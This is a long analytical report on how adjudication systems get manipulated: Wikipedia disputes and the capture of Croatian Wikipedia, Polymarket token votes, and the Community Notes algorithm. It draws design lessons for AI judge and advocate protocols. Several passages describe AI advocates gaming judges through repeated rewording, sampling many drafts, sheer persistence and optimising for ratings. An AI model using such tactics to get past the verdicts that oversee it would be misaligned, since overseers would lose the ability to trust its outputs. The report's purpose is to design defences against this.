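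Wikipedia's articles were more biased than *Britannica*'s and leaned further towards the Democrats. beSpacific's *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, gives the sample as 3,918 pairs of articles. Another summary, Stephen's Lighthouse's *Harvard Business School Working Paper Looks at Bias in Wikipedia*, reports that 73% of the Wikipedia articles contained partisan phrases, a much higher share than in *Britannica*. But Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and bias per word hardly differed. The gap in bias between paired articles was smaller when editors had revised the Wikipedia article more often.

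Greenstein and Zhu's earlier work suggests that revision usually doesn't remove much bias. In 2012 they found that Wikipedia's political coverage had started out leaning Democratic and moved towards the centre. According to Wikipedia's own article on its ideological bias, this happened mostly because people wrote new articles with the opposite slant rather than correcting the old ones. The two studies' findings are compatible if a minority of articles get enough attention to change substantially. Neither study measures accuracy, since an article can use both parties' phrases equally and still be wrong.

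An article's quality may also depend on who revises it. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; final version 2019) examined whether articles are better when their editors differ politically. The researchers scored each editor from −1 to +1 based on how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They then compared the variance of the scores among each article's editors with the article's quality, as graded by an algorithm on Wikipedia's six-step scale.

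Articles with more varied editors had higher grades, even after the researchers allowed for length, number of edits, number of editors and experience. A one-unit increase in variance among editors multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues or science.

The figure of 19 makes the effect sound larger than it is. It applies to a one-unit increase in variance, which is the most the scale allows, with half of the editors at each extreme. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04. An increase of that size would multiply the odds by 19^0.04, or about 1.12.

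The talk pages suggest why mixed groups might do better. Editors in these groups argued more but with less hostility, concentrated on fewer subjects, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially neutrality and the ban on original research. Editors of the Serbian Wikipedia also regarded their political differences as a strength, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). Some of the editors whom Shi and colleagues surveyed said that conflicts were more bitter, and often ended in bans, when a lone editor took on a like-minded group.

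Editors in the study chose which articles to work on, so the mixed groups may have attracted people who were better at collaborating. The political scores are crude because someone who edits articles about conservatism may be a critic of it. The researchers could check the scores against party identification for 28 American respondents, and the correlation was only 0.35. The algorithm matched human quality grades 63% of the time, and those grades don't directly measure whether an article is true.

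### How the neutrality rule hardened

In Wikipedia's early years, editors commonly took its neutrality policy to mean describing both sides. The article on homeopathy, for example, reported what advocates and critics said. By 2020, the article's first line described homeopathy as a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine.

Steinsson found the same change in a sample of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He graded the opening of each article from 2001 to 2020 on a five-step scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. None of the articles became more favourable to the fringe view.

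His explanation is about which editors stayed to interpret the rule. One camp wanted articles to state the findings of strong sources as fact. The other wanted a wider range of sources, with contested claims presented as opinions. The first camp won several early disputes, and arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mainly sanctioned editors from the second. New guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources followed between 2005 and 2008.

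Each defeat made the losing camp more likely to lose again. It had fewer people to share the reverts, so its members were more likely to break the three-revert rule. Some kept fighting until administrators banned them, some left or edited less, and others adapted to the new reading. Steinsson tracked the participants in contested votes and found that supporters of the fringe side had disappeared at a higher rate. Editors debated the Daily Mail's reliability for years before they deprecated it in 2017. He argues that they could do so then because many of the people who had blocked such proposals were gone.

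The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes the evidence as ample but raises two problems. Steinsson didn't publish his classification of individual editors, so other researchers can't easily check it. He also put conservatism in the same camp as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and gave little justification. A conservative who accepts mainstream medicine doesn't fit either camp. The grouping is also hard to reconcile with Greenstein and Zhu's finding that political coverage had moved from left to right, although they studied different articles and an earlier period.

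### Sourcing rules or turnover?

Turnover among editors, rather than persuasion, seems to have settled these disputes. If sourcing rules had worked by persuasion, many editors should have changed their minds once they saw the better sources, but Steinsson reports that many voted the same way for years. The Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules and for a long time produced very different articles, so the rules alone can't explain the result.

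But turnover doesn't explain why that camp won. An editor who wanted to present homeopathy as effective had few strong studies to cite, and would have been at a disadvantage in any argument about sources. Most plausibly, the sourcing rules helped determine which side lost, and the losers' departure made the result last. Researchers could test this by finding subjects where both camps stayed about the same size and checking whether the articles still changed after editors adopted the sourcing guidelines.

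*Templates and sovereignty* argues that in five language editions of Wikipedia, relatively few users wrote many of the most important rules and presented them as the community's consensus. Sanger objects more broadly in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, calling consensus an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. He is not a neutral observer, but Steinsson's account supports part of his complaint, in that an article can look settled because the people who objected to it have left.

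Wikipedia's process reached the right answer on homeopathy, but it could also preserve a wrong one if the better-informed side lost early and gave up. An article's stability is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless people who disagree with it are still around and able to challenge it.

### What AI judges could borrow

Written precedent would be easier for an AI protocol to use than it is for Wikipedia. A closer explains a ruling in a few sentences, but Zhang found no archive linking to all past requests, so the researchers had to reconstruct one from a bot's edits. An AI protocol could store every ruling with the exact claim, the passage, the date and the reason, and show similar cases to the next judge. Precedent should cover how to read a kind of claim, such as whether "linked to" in a source supports "causes" in a claim. Rulings on whether a source is reliable should be easier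 to reopen, because sources change and an early mistake would affect every later case that cites the source.

Many of the reasons requests go stale wouldn't apply to a model, which can read a discussion with 2,375 comments, the longest in Zhang's data, and doesn't risk making enemies. A vague or slanted question would still cause trouble, so the protocol should fix the wording of the claim before anyone argues about it.

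Wikipedia editors can easily reverse a change because the old version is always available. A protocol that only labels claims could make its verdicts just as easy to reverse, and could leave a disputed claim out of the answer until a second judge has ruled. But once a developer has used a verdict as a reward in training, correcting the verdict doesn't undo its effect on the model. Developers would need to hold contested verdicts back from training until the time for challenges has passed. They should also rehear a random sample of uncontested verdicts to estimate the overall error rate, which a list of only challenged decisions, like Wikipedia's list of challenged closures, can't provide.

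Limits on resubmitting rejected claims matter even more for AI than for people. An advocate that can keep rewording a rejected claim has the same advantage as a model that writes 64 drafts and submits one that passes. Wikipedia's editors discourage reopening a question soon after it is closed, but they accept that consensus can change. A protocol could be stricter by requiring the advocate to provide a new source or identify a specific error in the earlier ruling.

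A protocol should limit the number of attempts per claim rather than per advocate. Wikipedia's three-revert rule applies to each editor, so it already favours the side with more people. A developer can easily run a thousand copies of a model, so allowing each copy three attempts would hardly limit the total.

Training could also reproduce the turnover that Steinsson describes. An advocate trained on verdicts learns to stop making arguments that lose, including good arguments that an early judge misunderstood. Developers could guard against this by keeping older versions of the advocates and occasionally having them reargue settled cases before a new judge.

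## Organised advocacy and capture of the adjudicators

Wikipedia's dispute procedure relies on uninvolved editors to close discussions and on administrators to treat both sides alike. It breaks down if the people in those roles have a stake in the outcome. Political economists study a similar problem in government, state capture, in which a firm or faction takes over state institutions and runs them for its own benefit. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* applies the idea to Wikipedia. An adjudicating body is captured when people with a stake in its verdicts control it. Advocates can also do a lot of damage without capture, by outlasting their opponents in one dispute after another.

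### The Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. The Wikimedia Foundation asked an outside expert to investigate and published the assessment in June 2021. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the assessment found that the group's members seemed to be friends offline, share an ideology or be political allies.

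One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates. A checker comparing each estimate with its source might have found nothing wrong, because the distortion lay in treating the two kinds of source as equals.

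The group kept power by controlling appointments. On Wikipedia, a "bureaucrat" can appoint administrators, and for a time one member of the group was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another member installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who can use technical data such as IP addresses to detect sockpuppets (extra accounts run by one person under different names). An interviewee in the governance study said one of these checkusers later fabricated data to clear a member of the group. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech.

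The local safeguards failed because the people they were supposed to restrain also operated them. The edition had no written policy on blocking, and its page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one. The Serbian Wikipedia, which faced similar pressure from nationalists, had both. Early on, it made people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two, so no small circle could monopolise the roles. Later, it required voters in administrators' elections to have accounts at least three months old and some recent edits.

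The researchers concluded that three conditions together had left the Croatian edition open to capture: it was a valuable target, its leadership was closed to newcomers early on, and it relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules. This is plausible, but it is based on 15 interviews about two editions whose outcomes were already known, and comparing them can't show which condition mattered most.

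Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia*, written for The Signpost, that editors had complained since about 2007. The correction finally came from outside the edition in November 2020, when volunteers from across the Wikimedia projects banned the group's leader from all of them after a request for comment. The Foundation's expert saw the failure of earlier requests as a sign of significant weakness in the whole movement's governance. A Foundation official admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risk of running separate Wikipedias for mutually intelligible languages. The expert recommended choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and exploring a merger, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

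### The Holocaust in Poland

The English Wikipedia has far more editors and much more detailed rules, and nobody has shown that a faction controls its administrators. But in *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue that a group of editors spent years promoting a Polish nationalist account of the Holocaust there. They name 11 editors and examine 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and similar pages. They say the group cited unreliable sources and sometimes misrepresented reliable ones, and that the articles played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated Polish help for Jews as a result.

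The longest-lived falsehood they describe was an article's claim that the Germans had killed 200,000 people, mostly non-Jewish Poles, at a camp in Warsaw with a giant gas chamber. It lasted 15 years, until two editors removed it in 2019.

Another claim, in the article on Poles who rescued Jews, was that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. The article cited a 1989 book by Richard Lukas, which does estimate "a few thousand to fifty thousand". But research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number at about 800, and historians have since lowered it further. Because the book supports the claim, a judge would rule against it only if they had to consider the weight of the literature.

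The case of "Mark Paul" shows how advocates can get around a ban on a source. According to Grabowski and Klein, this is the pseudonym of one or more people who wrote long online documents that repeat antisemitic stereotypes. One document had 1,609 footnotes, which made it look scholarly. After a request for comment, editors decided in July 2018 not to use Mark Paul as a source. In February 2019, an editor closely paraphrased one of the documents, without citing it, in a new paragraph of the article on the history of Jews in Poland. The paragraph claimed that Jewish survivors had easily recovered their property after the war. In fact, many who tried met with violence, some of it deadly.

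Other editors removed the paragraph, and the group's members and allies restored it. An administrator blocked one of the people who had removed it, for calling it "antisemitic vandalism", then froze the article for a month. When the freeze ended, an editor replaced the paragraph with material from published scholarship. The ban had prevented editors from citing Mark Paul, but his claims had stayed in the article for weeks.

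In one Wikipedia dispute, a narrower rule on biographies of living people worked where objections to a source's reliability had failed. For seven years, the biography of the historian Antony Polonsky included criticism from a letter that an academic journal had declined to publish. An editor removed the criticism in 2019, and another restored it twice. The second editor gave in after a warning that the passage broke the biographies policy, which administrators take seriously.

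The accused editors reject the charges. One of them, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, published a reply in the journal *Holocaust Studies* in 2025, arguing that the essay had adopted a conspiracy theory spread by an internet troll. In their notes, Grabowski and Klein themselves identify an account that opposed the accused editors as a sockpuppet of the editor who made many of the corrections they praise. Grabowski had also faced a lawsuit in Poland that he attributes to proxies for the government, so he isn't a detached observer. Because the two historians chose their examples, the essay can't show what share of the articles was distorted. But Wikipedia keeps every edit, so readers can check each example.

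The essay prompted the Arbitration Committee to open a case on its own initiative, which was unprecedented according to Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*. Bri (2023) reports in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* that the committee ruled only on editors' conduct, not on history, and banned nobody from Wikipedia in the final decision. While the case was open, the committee did block one of the accused as a sockpuppet of another, whose original account had been blocked since 2011.

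The committee also changed the burden of proof for sources on the subject. If someone removes a source that isn't a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without first getting consensus. Defenders of a weak source can therefore no longer keep it in place by repeatedly restoring it.

Klein objected that the committee had missed the point. In The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, she summarises its message as "There’s no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." The sourcing restriction partly addresses her objection, but Lukas's book came from a university press and would probably qualify, and the restriction does nothing about a paraphrase that leaves out the source.

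### The Israeli–Palestinian conflict

The Arbitration Committee took a similar approach to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in January 2025. It banned eight editors, drawn from both sides, from the subject. It also created a restriction for people who edit about little else, which limits the subject to a third of their edits in any 30 days.

Two months later, the Anti-Defamation League accused about 30 editors of coordinating to slant articles against Israel. The League is an interested party, and Wikipedia's editors had downgraded it as a source on the conflict the year before. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that its preliminary review had found conclusions that the League's own data didn't support.

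The League returned to the subject in October 2026 with ADL's *Damage Done*. The main findings appear in Israel National News' *ADL: Wikipedia fails to fix distortions on Israel, Hamas, and Oct. 7* (2026):

- Nobody had systematically reviewed the work of the banned editors. Across six prominent articles, 91% of what one of them had contributed was still there.
- Coordinated editing had fallen by about 95%, but 19 accounts were still shaping articles. Eight came from the original group and 11 were newly identified.
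- On about six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of these accounts had edited, one of the 11 new accounts had made the latest edit.
- Editors had defended a sceptical treatment of sexual violence on October 7 with at least 89 reverts.

The first finding identifies a real gap, since a committee that rules only on conduct can remove an editor and leave the editor's text in place. But the 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of other experienced editors' work survives, and a biased editor can also write a lot of accurate text.

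The third finding is weaker. The League treats whoever made the latest edit as controlling the current text, although that edit may only have corrected a comma. The League also selected the 229 articles because these accounts had been active on them. Editors who follow the same subject will meet on the same pages and often agree, so overlap doesn't establish coordination. The League links the 95% fall to the scrutiny that followed its first report, but the committee's bans came earlier and may explain part of the fall.

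In one of the League's examples, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses out of the main article on Hamas and into a separate one called "Criticism of Hamas". The edit was made on 10 October 2023, three days after the Hamas attack on Israel. The main article was getting close to a million views a day, and the new one had far fewer readers. A citation checker would miss such a move because every sentence could keep its citation. Editors can have ordinary reasons to split a long article, so the edit alone doesn't prove an intention to hide anything.

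Wikipedia editors didn't defer to status in these disputes either. In November 2025, the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected to the article "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. He proposed saying that some governments, organisations and legal bodies had described it as genocide and others had rejected that description. Wilmot reports that editors, who had spent a huge amount of time weighing the evidence, told him to show his work and argue his position like anyone else. Responding this way is a useful safeguard against pressure from a powerful person, but a captured community would also refuse to defer to an outsider, so we can't tell from the refusal whether the editors had weighed the sources fairly.

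### Editing for money

In August 2015, English Wikipedia administrators blocked 381 accounts belonging to a paid-editing ring. Volunteers named the case Orangemoody after the first account they identified. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's announcement, the ring looked for draft articles that reviewers had rejected, mostly about businesses and artists. Its members contacted the people concerned, sometimes posing as established editors, and offered to get the article published for a fee. Some later asked for regular payments to protect the article from deletion.

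One of the ring's accounts would write an article, and another would approve it while posing as an independent reviewer, which defeated the safeguard of a second reader. Checkusers eventually connected the accounts through technical data, and editors deleted 210 articles. Investigators examined edits from a little over three months, but the ring had probably been operating for longer.

Unlike the nationalist editors, the ring did not need to win arguments, because it worked on obscure subjects where nobody was likely to object. Its own accounts' behaviour largely exposed it, and it was caught with the same tool that the Croatian group had given its friends access to.

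### Bets that token holders settle

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events. Many of its questions are to be settled by a "consensus of credible reporting", which makes them a form of source-grounded adjudication. Disputes go to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. The process has five steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which was $750 in spring 2025.
2. If nobody challenges the proposal in time, it stands and Polymarket pays the winners.
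3. After a challenge, someone makes a new proposal. A challenge to that one sends the question to the token holders.
4. The holders vote in secret, and each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
5. The votes become public and the majority wins. As DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, explains, those who voted with the minority pay a penalty.

The penalty is there to discourage people from voting for obvious falsehoods. But it depends on what the other voters do, not on what happened:

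expected penalty for voting "Yes" = penalty × P(majority votes "No")

Suppose voters are penalised for disagreeing with the majority, and one voter is 90% sure that the right answer is "Yes" but thinks there is a 70% chance that most votes will be for "No". The voter's expected loss is 0.7 penalties for voting "Yes" and only 0.3 for voting "No". Honest voting therefore minimises the expected penalty when everyone expects everyone else to be honest, but not when they expect a large holder to push the result the other way.

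In 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. In late June, he appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers. The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet* reports that the BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit. But some bettors argued that it wasn't formal enough. Bettors had already traded more than $58 million on the question.

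The first proposed answer was "Yes". According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, challengers then proposed "No", others challenged that, and the question went to a vote. The token holders chose "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* records claims of manipulation after both answers.

The ruling had some support, since the rules didn't define "suit" and an identical question in May had ended in "No" after Zelensky wore a similar outfit. Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that he hadn't seen any evidence of collusion. But holders were supposed to judge what credible reports said, and the vote didn't require them to cite any. They could vote according to their own idea of a suit, the May precedent or their bets. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes such outcomes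 as the work of anonymous traders arguing in an online chatroom.

Voting power is also concentrated. CoinDesk's *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* (2025) cites data showing that large holders own 95% of UMA tokens, compared with just over half for ether, a much bigger cryptocurrency. Some of those holders may be exchanges that keep tokens for many customers. But a holder can decide a vote without having a majority. If other voters split 600,000 to 400,000 for "Yes", someone with 250,000 tokens can turn the result to "No" with only a fifth of the votes cast. Only the losing side is penalised, so this voter avoids the penalty and can also collect on a bet.

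A plainer failure had happened that March. Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, and the question was settled as "Yes" although no agreement existed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large holder's votes. Polymarket admitted that the result had gone against its users' expectations but let the payout stand.

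One of the site's most successful traders, quoted by CoinDesk, openly bets on how UMA will rule instead of on the facts. Anyone whose reward depends on verdicts has the same incentive, including an AI advocate in training.

### Bad sources, misdescribed sources and persistence

| Case | Main methods | How long it lasted | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian Wikipedia | Control of appointments, blocks, sockpuppets, false balance | About ten years | Volunteers from across the Wikimedia projects |
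| Holocaust in Poland | Weak sources, misdescribed scholarship, repeated reverts | Up to 15 years for one claim | Other editors, one article at a time; later a new sourcing rule |
| Israeli–Palestinian conflict (the League's account) | Repeated reverts, moving material to less-read pages | Continuing, and disputed | The committee banned editors but left their text |
| Orangemoody | Sockpuppets posing as independent reviewers | At least three months | Volunteer investigators |
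| Polymarket's minerals question | One holder's large block of votes | Permanent | Nobody |

Advocates in these cases cited bad sources and misdescribed others, but persistence did more to keep their distortions in place. An editor can remove a weak citation in a minute, but the Mark Paul paragraph survived because several people restored it, and in Croatia the people who might have removed such material lost their accounts. These cases all became public, so they might not include campaigns that relied on subtle misdescription and never started a dispute.

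AI systems acting as advocates could persist with almost no effort, and a model could write a document with 1,609 footnotes far more quickly than Mark Paul could. Misdescribing a good source is already easy for people, so AI changes that less.

An AI checker with the full text of the source can catch misdescription more easily than the other methods, though current checkers still miss some of it. A list of admissible sources catches weak sources that someone has already rated. A protocol that rejects any claim without a citation would stop the Mark Paul trick of dropping the citation, but an advocate could still attach a respectable source that covers only part of the paragraph.

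Moving or omitting material is much harder to catch. When an editor changes an existing article, a program can list every cited statement the edit removed and prompt the editor for a reason. An AI system's new answer has no earlier version to compare it with, so a checker could miss an omission, as it could with the seven purifier trials.

Numbers are a problem that the rules can largely remove. Besides limiting the number of attempts per claim, a protocol can choose its judges at random instead of letting volunteers come forward. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority, and a share c of the pool is biased towards one side. The chance that biased judges control the panel is

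P(biased majority) = 3c² − 2c³

If three adjudicators are drawn at random from a large pool in which 20% of people are biased, the chance that at least two of them are biased is about 10%. If anyone can volunteer, and so many interested people do that 60% of the pool is biased, the chance rises to about 65%. Three copies of one model don't give the protection of three independent adjudicators, because they share the same biases and would often be wrong together.

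Random selection doesn't help if one party chooses the whole pool, as the Croatian administrators did. In AI oversight, that party is likely to be the developer, which often trains the advocate, picks the judge and profits from favourable verdicts. The Croatian case suggests giving an outside body the power to replace judges and hear appeals. That body would also need access to the raw records, since the group's own checkuser had falsified what others could see.

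The UMA vote also suggests never rewarding judges for agreeing with each other. Organisers can instead mix in claims whose correct rulings they already know, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists, and score each judge on those. Judges then gain nothing by voting with a powerful faction, as long as they can't tell which claims are the tests.

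## Requiring agreement between opposed raters in Community Notes

Drawing judges at random limits how many a faction can supply. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead lets the faction vote and tries to discount its votes afterwards. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, and X shows only those notes to all its users. The system began in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

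Raters can tick reasons for a rating, such as "good sources" or "incorrect", but they mainly judge whether the note is helpful. A rater may open the cited source, rely on what they already know, or do neither.

### The rating model

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the model at the centre of the algorithm. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

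predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- **μ, the overall mean,** captures how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **iᵤ, the rater intercept,** captures how generous this rater is compared with others.
- **iₙ, the note intercept,** captures how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else. This number decides whether X shows the note.
- **fᵤ × fₙ, the rater factor times the note factor,** captures how well the note's slant fits the rater's viewpoint. If the two factors have the same sign, the product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

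The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about raters' politics, and searches for the values that best reproduce those ratings. Two raters who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with factors of opposite sign. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the rater factor closely matches political ideology in practice, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

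The search minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty, known as regularisation, is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors, so when viewpoint and helpfulness explain a set of ratings about equally well, the algorithm tends to attribute the ratings to viewpoint. The penalty also pulls the intercept towards zero when a note has few ratings, so even a good note can fall short of the helpfulness threshold.

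The basic rule is to show a note if its intercept is above 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Two notes and two camps

Suppose raters belong to two camps of equal size, with factors of +1 and −1. The overall mean is 0.15, all rater intercepts are zero, and there is no regularisation. In the first camp, 80% of raters call a note helpful, and in the second, 20% do. The model has to match both averages:

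0.15 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.80

0.15 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.20

Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.35, and subtracting them gives fₙ = 0.30. The intercept is below 0.40, so X doesn't show the note. If 60% of each camp had called it helpful, the intercept would have been 0.45 and the factor zero, and X would have shown it.

With equal camps, a simple average would give the same result, since the first note has 50% approval overall and the second 60%. The results differ when one camp has more raters. If 90 raters come from the first camp and 10 from the second, the first note gets 74 "helpful" ratings out of 100 and would win a majority vote. Its intercept is still 0.35, because the model attributes the extra approval to the first camp's larger numbers. The second note gets only 60 "helpful" ratings but still passes.

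A note can still pass the basic rule when most of one camp rejects it. If everyone in the first camp and 20% of the second call a note helpful, its intercept is 0.45 and its factor is 0.40, so it passes.

### Rules beyond the threshold

X has added other rules that can hold such a note back. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a filter blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive. A blocked note keeps the status "needs more ratings", in case people from the other side come to support it.

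X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the system's public documentation, describes further rules. If raters who would rarely be expected to tag a note "incorrect" do so surprisingly often, the note needs a higher score to appear or can't appear at all. A note gets the status "not helpful" if at least three raters from each side have rated it, the average rating is 0.4 or less on each side, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less. X also runs separate versions of the model for particular topics and for countries where the system is new.

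As of March 2025, X also held every note back for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. The delay could last up to 180 minutes if a second model predicted that the note would soon lose its "helpful" status. That model bases its prediction partly on whether ratings arrived in a burst.

As another safeguard, the algorithm excludes unreliable raters, meaning those whose ratings match the final verdicts on notes less than two thirds of the time.

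### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on one well-documented subject. In a 2024 study, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Medical claims have authoritative sources that a note can link to, so the figure may be lower for breaking news or politics.

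However, accurate notes often stay hidden. Truong and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that only 8.3% of notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status. In one of those studies, 74% of misleading posts that had received an accurate note never displayed it. In the terms used for other judges, Community Notes accepts few false claims but rejects most true ones, largely because too few people rate them.

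Notes also arrive late. The average delay in the 2021–2025 data was 26 hours. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, and adds that posts get most of their views in their first hours. The R Street Institute's more recent median of about six hours isn't directly comparable, because it is measured from when the note is written to when it gets a verdict.

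Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But if three quarters of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% prevents less than 12% of the total.

Much of the checking behind these notes comes from professionals. According to research that Miller and colleagues cite, notes on false claims that had already been documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Another team found that volunteers were faster than professional fact-checkers but tended to build on their work on common false claims. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has ended its professional fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own notes. If other platforms do the same, volunteers may have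 fewer professional checks to cite.

Good sources seem to improve a note's ratings, though none of these studies varied the source while keeping the text the same. Li and Bakker compared notes by their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. The AI notes cited outlets rated higher for factual reporting (3.48 versus 3.21 on a 0-to-5 scale). Raters who gave at least some approval ticked "good sources" for 58% of the AI notes and 51% of the human ones, averaged over posts. The AI notes were also longer and more neutral in tone, so the sources may explain only part of their higher ratings.

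### Raters who vote against good notes

Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ratings, because nobody knows how helpful or biased real notes are. They gave each simulated note and rater true values, generated ratings from those values, and ran X's published code to see whether it recovered the values. The two most important error rates are the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish and the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

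When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the published ones were unhelpful. A second test used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. Even under good conditions, the algorithm held back at least 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. Under strong polarisation among notes, nearly 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. These unhelpful notes include some that were almost helpful enough to publish. In the baseline without bad raters, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published.

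The researchers next added raters who deliberately voted against helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently and without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter for unreliable raters removed most of these saboteurs while they were rare. But it removes raters whose votes don't match the final verdicts, so the saboteurs passed once there were enough of them to change the verdicts. The penalty for minority voters in UMA's token votes has the same weakness.

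A coordinated group could suppress notes more selectively. When about 20% of raters opposed only the helpful notes with one political slant, the algorithm suppressed all of those notes and treated the rest as before. If raters were also polarised and chose notes according to slant, as few as 5% could be enough.

These thresholds assume that the saboteurs can recognise a note that deserves publication and, in the starkest results, that they vote against it every time. Twelve percent of X's rater pool in June 2025 would have been about 138,000 people, which is a lot for a secret campaign. But the simulation spreads the saboteurs over all the notes, whereas a real campaign can send everyone to one note, and many notes have only a few dozen ratings.

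Columbia Journalism Review describes such a campaign. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine, and a note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. The note lost its status about a day later. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel. Notes also lose their status without such appeals, so the timing doesn't prove that this one worked.

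X's check for bursts of ratings offers little protection here. It can delay a note's first appearance by up to three hours, but the note in the case above was already on display.

### Notes written by AI

In July 2025, X began letting people use AI to write notes, and it admitted the first AI writer that September. People still rate the notes. X requires every note sent through its interface for AI writers to link to a source.

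A new AI writer must pass three checks on its latest 50 drafts before raters see any of its notes. At least 95% of the drafts must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. Enough drafts must also score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. None of these checks compares the note with its source.

The number of notes an AI writer may submit then depends on its hit rate:

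hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes counted

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Operators who want their notes widely seen therefore have a strong reason to optimise for ratings.

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built at SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. They report how it handled posts from its largest feed over 28 days in June 2026:

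| Stage | Who or what decides | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| A post enters the feed | X users, by requesting a note or questioning the post | 682,889 |
| The post seems worth a note | A model that predicts whether any note on it will reach "helpful" status | 116,649 |
| A draft exists | Two versions of Grok, which search the web and may decline to write | 76,787 |
| The writer submits a note | AI filters that reject drafts unlikely to succeed | 8,981 |
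| X shows the note | Human raters, through the scoring algorithm | 946 |

Raters therefore saw notes on just over 1% of these posts. One version of Grok had extra training on what people had previously found helpful. Each version writes up to three drafts, and the software keeps the one with the best predicted reception. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Early deletion saves volunteers' time but gives the earliest raters considerable influence.

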